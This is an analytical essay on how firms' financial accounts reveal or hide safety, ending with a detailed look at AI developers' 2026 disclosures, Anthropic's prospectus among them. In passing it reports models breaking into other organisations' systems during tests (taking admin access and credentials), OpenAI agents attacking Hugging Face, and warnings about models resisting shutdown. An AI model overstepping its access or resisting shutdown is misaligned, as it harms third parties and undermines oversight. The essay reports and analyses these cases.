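A company's accounts record what an accident costs the company, but much of the harm may fall on others. The explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant, for example, interrupted the gas supply to thousands of businesses. If a bakery lost $5,000 in sales and Esso never had to compensate it, that loss would not appear in Esso's accounts. Researchers who measure accidents by their cost to the firm will therefore underestimate the harm from those that mostly affect outsiders.

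Safety spending is just as hard to find. Companies don't usually track it, so they record a stronger hoisting cable as equipment and an hour of training as wages. Alcoa limited forklifts to four miles per hour on one production floor to prevent collisions. The main drawback of such a rule is slower work, which no line in the accounts would show. One drilling company, Patterson-UTI, estimated that it had spent $150 million on training and safety improvements over about a decade. Without many such estimates, researchers can't tell whether a firm that cut its budget spent less on safety or on something else, such as advertising.

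The studies also cover too few years to include many disasters. Cohn and Wardlaw had eight years of data. A plant with a 2% chance of a major explosion each year has an 85% chance of getting through eight years without one (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85). If its owner skips maintenance throughout, the plant will probably look successful in the accounts, with lower costs and steady profits.

Cause and effect can also run in either direction. An explosion can close a plant and force its owner to borrow. Risk-management programmes raise the same problem, since a board may appoint its first chief risk officer because of a disaster. It helps to check which came first, as Cohn and Wardlaw did with debt, but annual accounts often can't show the order of events within a year.

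Listed companies also report one set of figures for all their sites, which can hide differences in safety between them. A firm might have 900 office workers with 1 injury per 100 people a year and 100 factory workers with 21, giving a company-wide rate of 3. If it sells the factory, its rate drops to 1 without anyone's work becoming safer. The better studies avoid this by using injury records for each workplace, but they still have to assign the same company-wide measure of debt or risk management to every site.

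Researchers often infer that a firm has a programme from the words in its filings. In Gao and colleagues' data, the share of firms with enterprise risk management rose from 30% in 2009 to 35% in 2010, the largest annual increase. American regulators also began to require more disclosure about risk oversight in 2010, so some of the increase may have come from firms that started to mention a programme rather than firms that started one.

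Misclassifying which firms have a programme usually makes a real effect look smaller. Suppose firms with a programme average 8 injuries and firms without one average 10. If a researcher puts a fifth of each group in the wrong category, the averages become 8.4 and 9.6, so the apparent benefit falls from 2 injuries to 1.2. Misclassification can also exaggerate the effect if firms with good safety records are more willing to write about their programmes. Those firms would then be more likely to count as adopters, and the programme would look effective even if it did nothing.

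## What AI developers' own accounts show and leave out

Researchers can link debt to injuries at listed manufacturers because those firms publish comparable financial accounts every year. But most leading AI developers either published no accounts until recently or belong to much larger corporate groups.

### Which developers publish accounts

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent American regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document that tells potential shareholders about a company's business, finances and risks. It published a version on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. OpenAI had also filed by June, according to Parekh (2026), but investors did not expect it to list until 2027.

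| Developer | Financial information by December 2026 | Obstacle for a study of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public prospectus, listed in November | No annual report as a listed company yet |
| OpenAI | Company statements and press reports | Outsiders can't check the figures |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June | Mixed with rockets and rented computing power |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba | Annual reports for the whole group | AI development mixed with advertising, shopping or software |
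| Z.ai, MiniMax | Filings in Hong Kong | Short records under different reporting rules |

Press reports on private developers often give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, a run rate of about $68 billion. The company's revenue for the first nine months of the year was only $33.2 billion. A run rate assumes that current sales will continue, and no auditor checks it.

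American rules require audits only of full-year figures, even in a prospectus. That requirement covers Anthropic's computing costs for 2025, which Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts at $7.3 billion, but not the nearly $9 billion for the first half of 2026.

Revenue is also a poor proxy for exposure. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI subsidiary up to $120.5 billion for computing power, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. A researcher who used the subsidiary's revenue to estimate how much people used its Grok models would wrongly include those payments.

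### What Anthropic's prospectus adds about safety

According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives new details of the incidents in which four of its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. One early model gained administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. To calculate an incident rate, a researcher would also need to know how many similar tests ended without a break-in.

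Anthropic also said in the filing that it had delayed training a new model because it wanted better protection against theft of its technology. Investors can sue a company over false statements of fact in a prospectus, so the filing is somewhat better evidence than a blog post making the same claim.

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so stricter enforcement would directly reduce its revenue.

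This could become a useful measure, but it is hard to interpret now. Anthropic expects the share to fall as enforcement improves. Blocking rule-breakers sooner would lower it, but so would catching fewer of them. Not all of these customers are dangerous, either. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says they probably include rival developers that train their own models on Claude's answers, which costs Anthropic money but does not necessarily hurt anyone.

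### Why warnings to investors are weak evidence

Anthropic's IPO filing lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, including that its models might design weapons or resist shutdown. Companies commonly list a wide range of risks before going public, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

AI developers have a legal reason to warn investors about the dangers of their technology. Shareholders who lose money will find it harder to claim that a company misled them if it warned them of the danger, whether or not it did anything about the risk. Anthropic wrote that it works to reduce catastrophic risks but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). A careless developer could publish that sentence just as easily as a careful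 one, so under Spence's theory of signalling, readers can't use it to tell them apart.

Readers also disagree about how candid the warnings are. Several news reports described them as startlingly frank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. A researcher who scored developers by how often their filings mention catastrophe would have to decide whether a high score meant more danger or more candour.

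Statements about the past are more useful than general warnings that something "may" happen, because researchers can check them against incident reports. One example is the first risk factor's statement that Anthropic's models "have in the past behaved" in unintended or misaligned ways. But companies describe past events mainly when those events could matter to investors, so they may never disclose a near miss that cost them nothing.

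### Where safety spending goes in the accounts

American accounting rules do not require a separate figure for safety spending. The Indian Express's breakdown of Anthropic's costs gives $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but nothing for safety. Accountants could reasonably put safety work under several headings:

- Research and development would include the pay of people who test models for dangerous abilities, and the computing power they use.
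- The cost of serving customers would include filters that check each conversation.
- Administration would include compliance staff, lawyers and insurance.
- Security for model weights could go under any of these, or under infrastructure.

Some spending also has two purposes. Suppose a $100 million training run teaches a model both to follow instructions better and to refuse dangerous requests. A developer could report any amount from zero to $100 million as safety spending, so two developers doing identical work could report very different amounts.

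Hindustan Times reports one specific commitment, $200 million to work with governments to study how AI changes economies and society. This research may be worthwhile, but it wouldn't stop an AI agent from escaping a sandbox.

### Shares of computing power and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team researching how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had disbanded the team by May 2024, when Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI had not published how it divided its computing power, so outsiders could not check whether it had kept the pledge.

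The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total then doubled every year, the same amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later (20% / 2³). A useful disclosure would give both the computing power used for safety and the total for the same period.

A developer could also use a large share of its computing power for safety work that creates danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of dangerous abilities. Most developers would count such a test as safety work, so the computing power used in the attack would have increased OpenAI's reported safety share.

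Staff numbers have similar problems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September. If 5% worked on safety, that would be 265 people. But Anthropic's first-half revenue was more than 13 times that of a year earlier, so even a safety team that had doubled might have far more activity to watch per person. AI also does a growing part of the work. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Mint, so headcount is a weaker guide than it used to be to how much a team can do.

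Staff departures might be more informative. Nolan notes that Anthropic warned investors it could lose staff who felt it no longer lived up to its safety values. A wave of resignations from safety teams could reveal problems that managers would not disclose. But people also leave for better pay, and after a share listing many can afford to stop working.

### Insurance terms

Insurance premiums would be a good measure of safety if insurers could judge how likely each developer was to cause harm and set premiums to match. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer does something similar, using inspection ratings to set premiums.

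Insurers cannot yet do the same for AI. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the insurance industry could cover. An insurer has little reason to care about harm above a policy's limit. Suppose two developers each have a 1% yearly chance of an accident and $1 billion of cover. One developer's accident would cause $1 billion of damage and the other's $100 billion. The insurer would expect to pay an average of $10 million a year for each, so it could charge both the same premium.

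Insurers have also been writing policies that exclude AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in filings for general business policies across 49 states by mid-2026, though an insurer may file the same wording in many states. The article adds that insurers have so far made limited use of AI exclusions. These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI, and a clause that excludes every AI system can't show which developer's models are safer.

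Insurance policies written specifically for AI could become more useful evidence of a developer's risk. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and an insurer might one day charge less for one developer's model than for another's. But underwriters have few past losses to learn from, so for now a higher premium could mean only that the insurer is unsure. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the cost of insuring Anthropic's directors and executives has been rising, but a company preparing to sell shares would expect that anyway because it will have more shareholders who could sue.

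### Lawsuits

Lawsuits would be a good measure of safety if people harmed by AI usually sued and courts usually identified the developer responsible. The largest sum that Sellers reports from the prospectus is a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. A study that ranked developers' safety by settlement costs would place Anthropic below a developer whose model had helped criminals commit fraud without anyone finding out.

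*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm. Because the suit makes the same allegation against several companies, it does little to distinguish between them. California's case against OpenAI is more specific and could reveal internal records of 80 alleged incidents. Those records would probably be more useful to researchers than the size of any fine.

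Lawsuits over AI incidents will appear late in developers' financial accounts. American companies record a loss from a lawsuit only once it is probable and they can estimate it. A developer might therefore report no cost for years after an incident, then a large one in a year with no incidents.

### Share prices

Economists often measure how bad investors think an event is by comparing the company's share price just before and just after it. They couldn't do this for the incidents Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026, because neither company had listed shares at the time.

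Anthropic's first day of trading suggests that the method will detect only very costly events. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97. That 13% fall cut the company's value by roughly $260 billion, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive. First days are unusually volatile, but if the price later moves by a typical 3% a day for ordinary reasons, an incident would have to move it by about 6%, or more than $100 billion, to stand out clearly.

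A developer's share price might not fall even after a serious incident, because investors care about future profits, and a model that hacks its way out of a test has also shown skills that customers may pay for. Alphabet's and Meta's share prices also respond to news about advertising, which would make the effect of an AI incident even harder to isolate.

### Whether debt and losses matter at AI developers

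Cohn and Wardlaw found that firms had more injuries after their debts rose. It isn't obvious how to apply that result to Anthropic, which made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter but had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

The usual measure of debt would be misleading here. Anthropic raised some of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes rose in value as investors valued the company more highly, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss. That loss made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, though the company paid out no cash for it.

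Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and $20 billion in such notes, giving it a debt-to-assets ratio of 20%. If investor demand raises the value of the notes to $60 billion, the ratio rises to 60%. Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate, applied mechanically, would then predict about 10% more injuries (40 / 22 × 5.6%) at a company that had just become more attractive to investors. The ratio would fall again when the notes turned into shares, without any change in how the company is run.

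Most commitments to buy computing power do not count as debt until the supplier delivers it. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. The Indian Express reports that these include minimum payments of $269.4 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, most of which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity.

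Anthropic's largely fixed bills are the best reason to think that financial pressure could affect safety. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage and could cut back. Anthropic acknowledges that it needs to release more capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay releases. If sales slowed, managers would have a strong reason to release a model before its tests were finished.

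The counterargument is that Anthropic can easily pay for safety work. The share sale raised about $79.4 billion, and a separate sale to companies including Nvidia and Microsoft raised another $26 billion. Together with the cash it held in September, this gave Anthropic about $237 billion before later spending, more than three times what it must pay within a year. Its operations also brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026.

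But developers may be shorter of time than of money. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, or about 14% a month. If delaying a model set all of that growth back by one month, third-quarter revenue would have been about 12% lower, a loss of $2 billion. Hiring 200 safety researchers at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year. The example exaggerates the cost of delay, since revenue doesn't depend on a single model, but it shows why a developer with plenty of cash might gladly hire researchers and still resist waiting for their results.

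This resembles the situation in the metal mines, where high prices brought in money for safety but also made each hour of lost production more expensive. For a fast-growing developer, the mines are probably a better guide than the evidence on debt. The debt findings could matter more if growth stopped while the payments for computing power continued. They may already apply better to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Mint reported that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter while Anthropic made a small operating profit.

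Anthropic's voting structure could reduce pressure from investors. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore can't force the company to release a model or to be more careful.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promising on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and not to bend to business pressure. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down except as part of an industry-wide effort. Both could be true if Anthropic delays individual models that fail its tests but otherwise keeps pace with competitors. How long it delays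 models when a rival is ahead would be better evidence than either statement.

### Disclosures that would make the accounts useful

A few additional figures, published every year under the same definitions, would let researchers compare developers and follow each one over time:

- spending on safety by function, such as testing before release, monitoring models in use and protecting weights, with a stated rule for dividing costs that serve two purposes
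- the computing power used for each of these functions, alongside the company's total for the same year
- incidents and near misses per million agent runs, by severity, with separate figures for internal tests and a note of whether staff or outsiders found them
- the number of training runs and releases that the company delayed for safety reasons, and for how long
- revenue from customers it later blocked, and the average time between the first warning sign and the block
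- the limits, main exclusions and price of its insurance against harm to others
- separate figures for the AI developer where it belongs to a larger group
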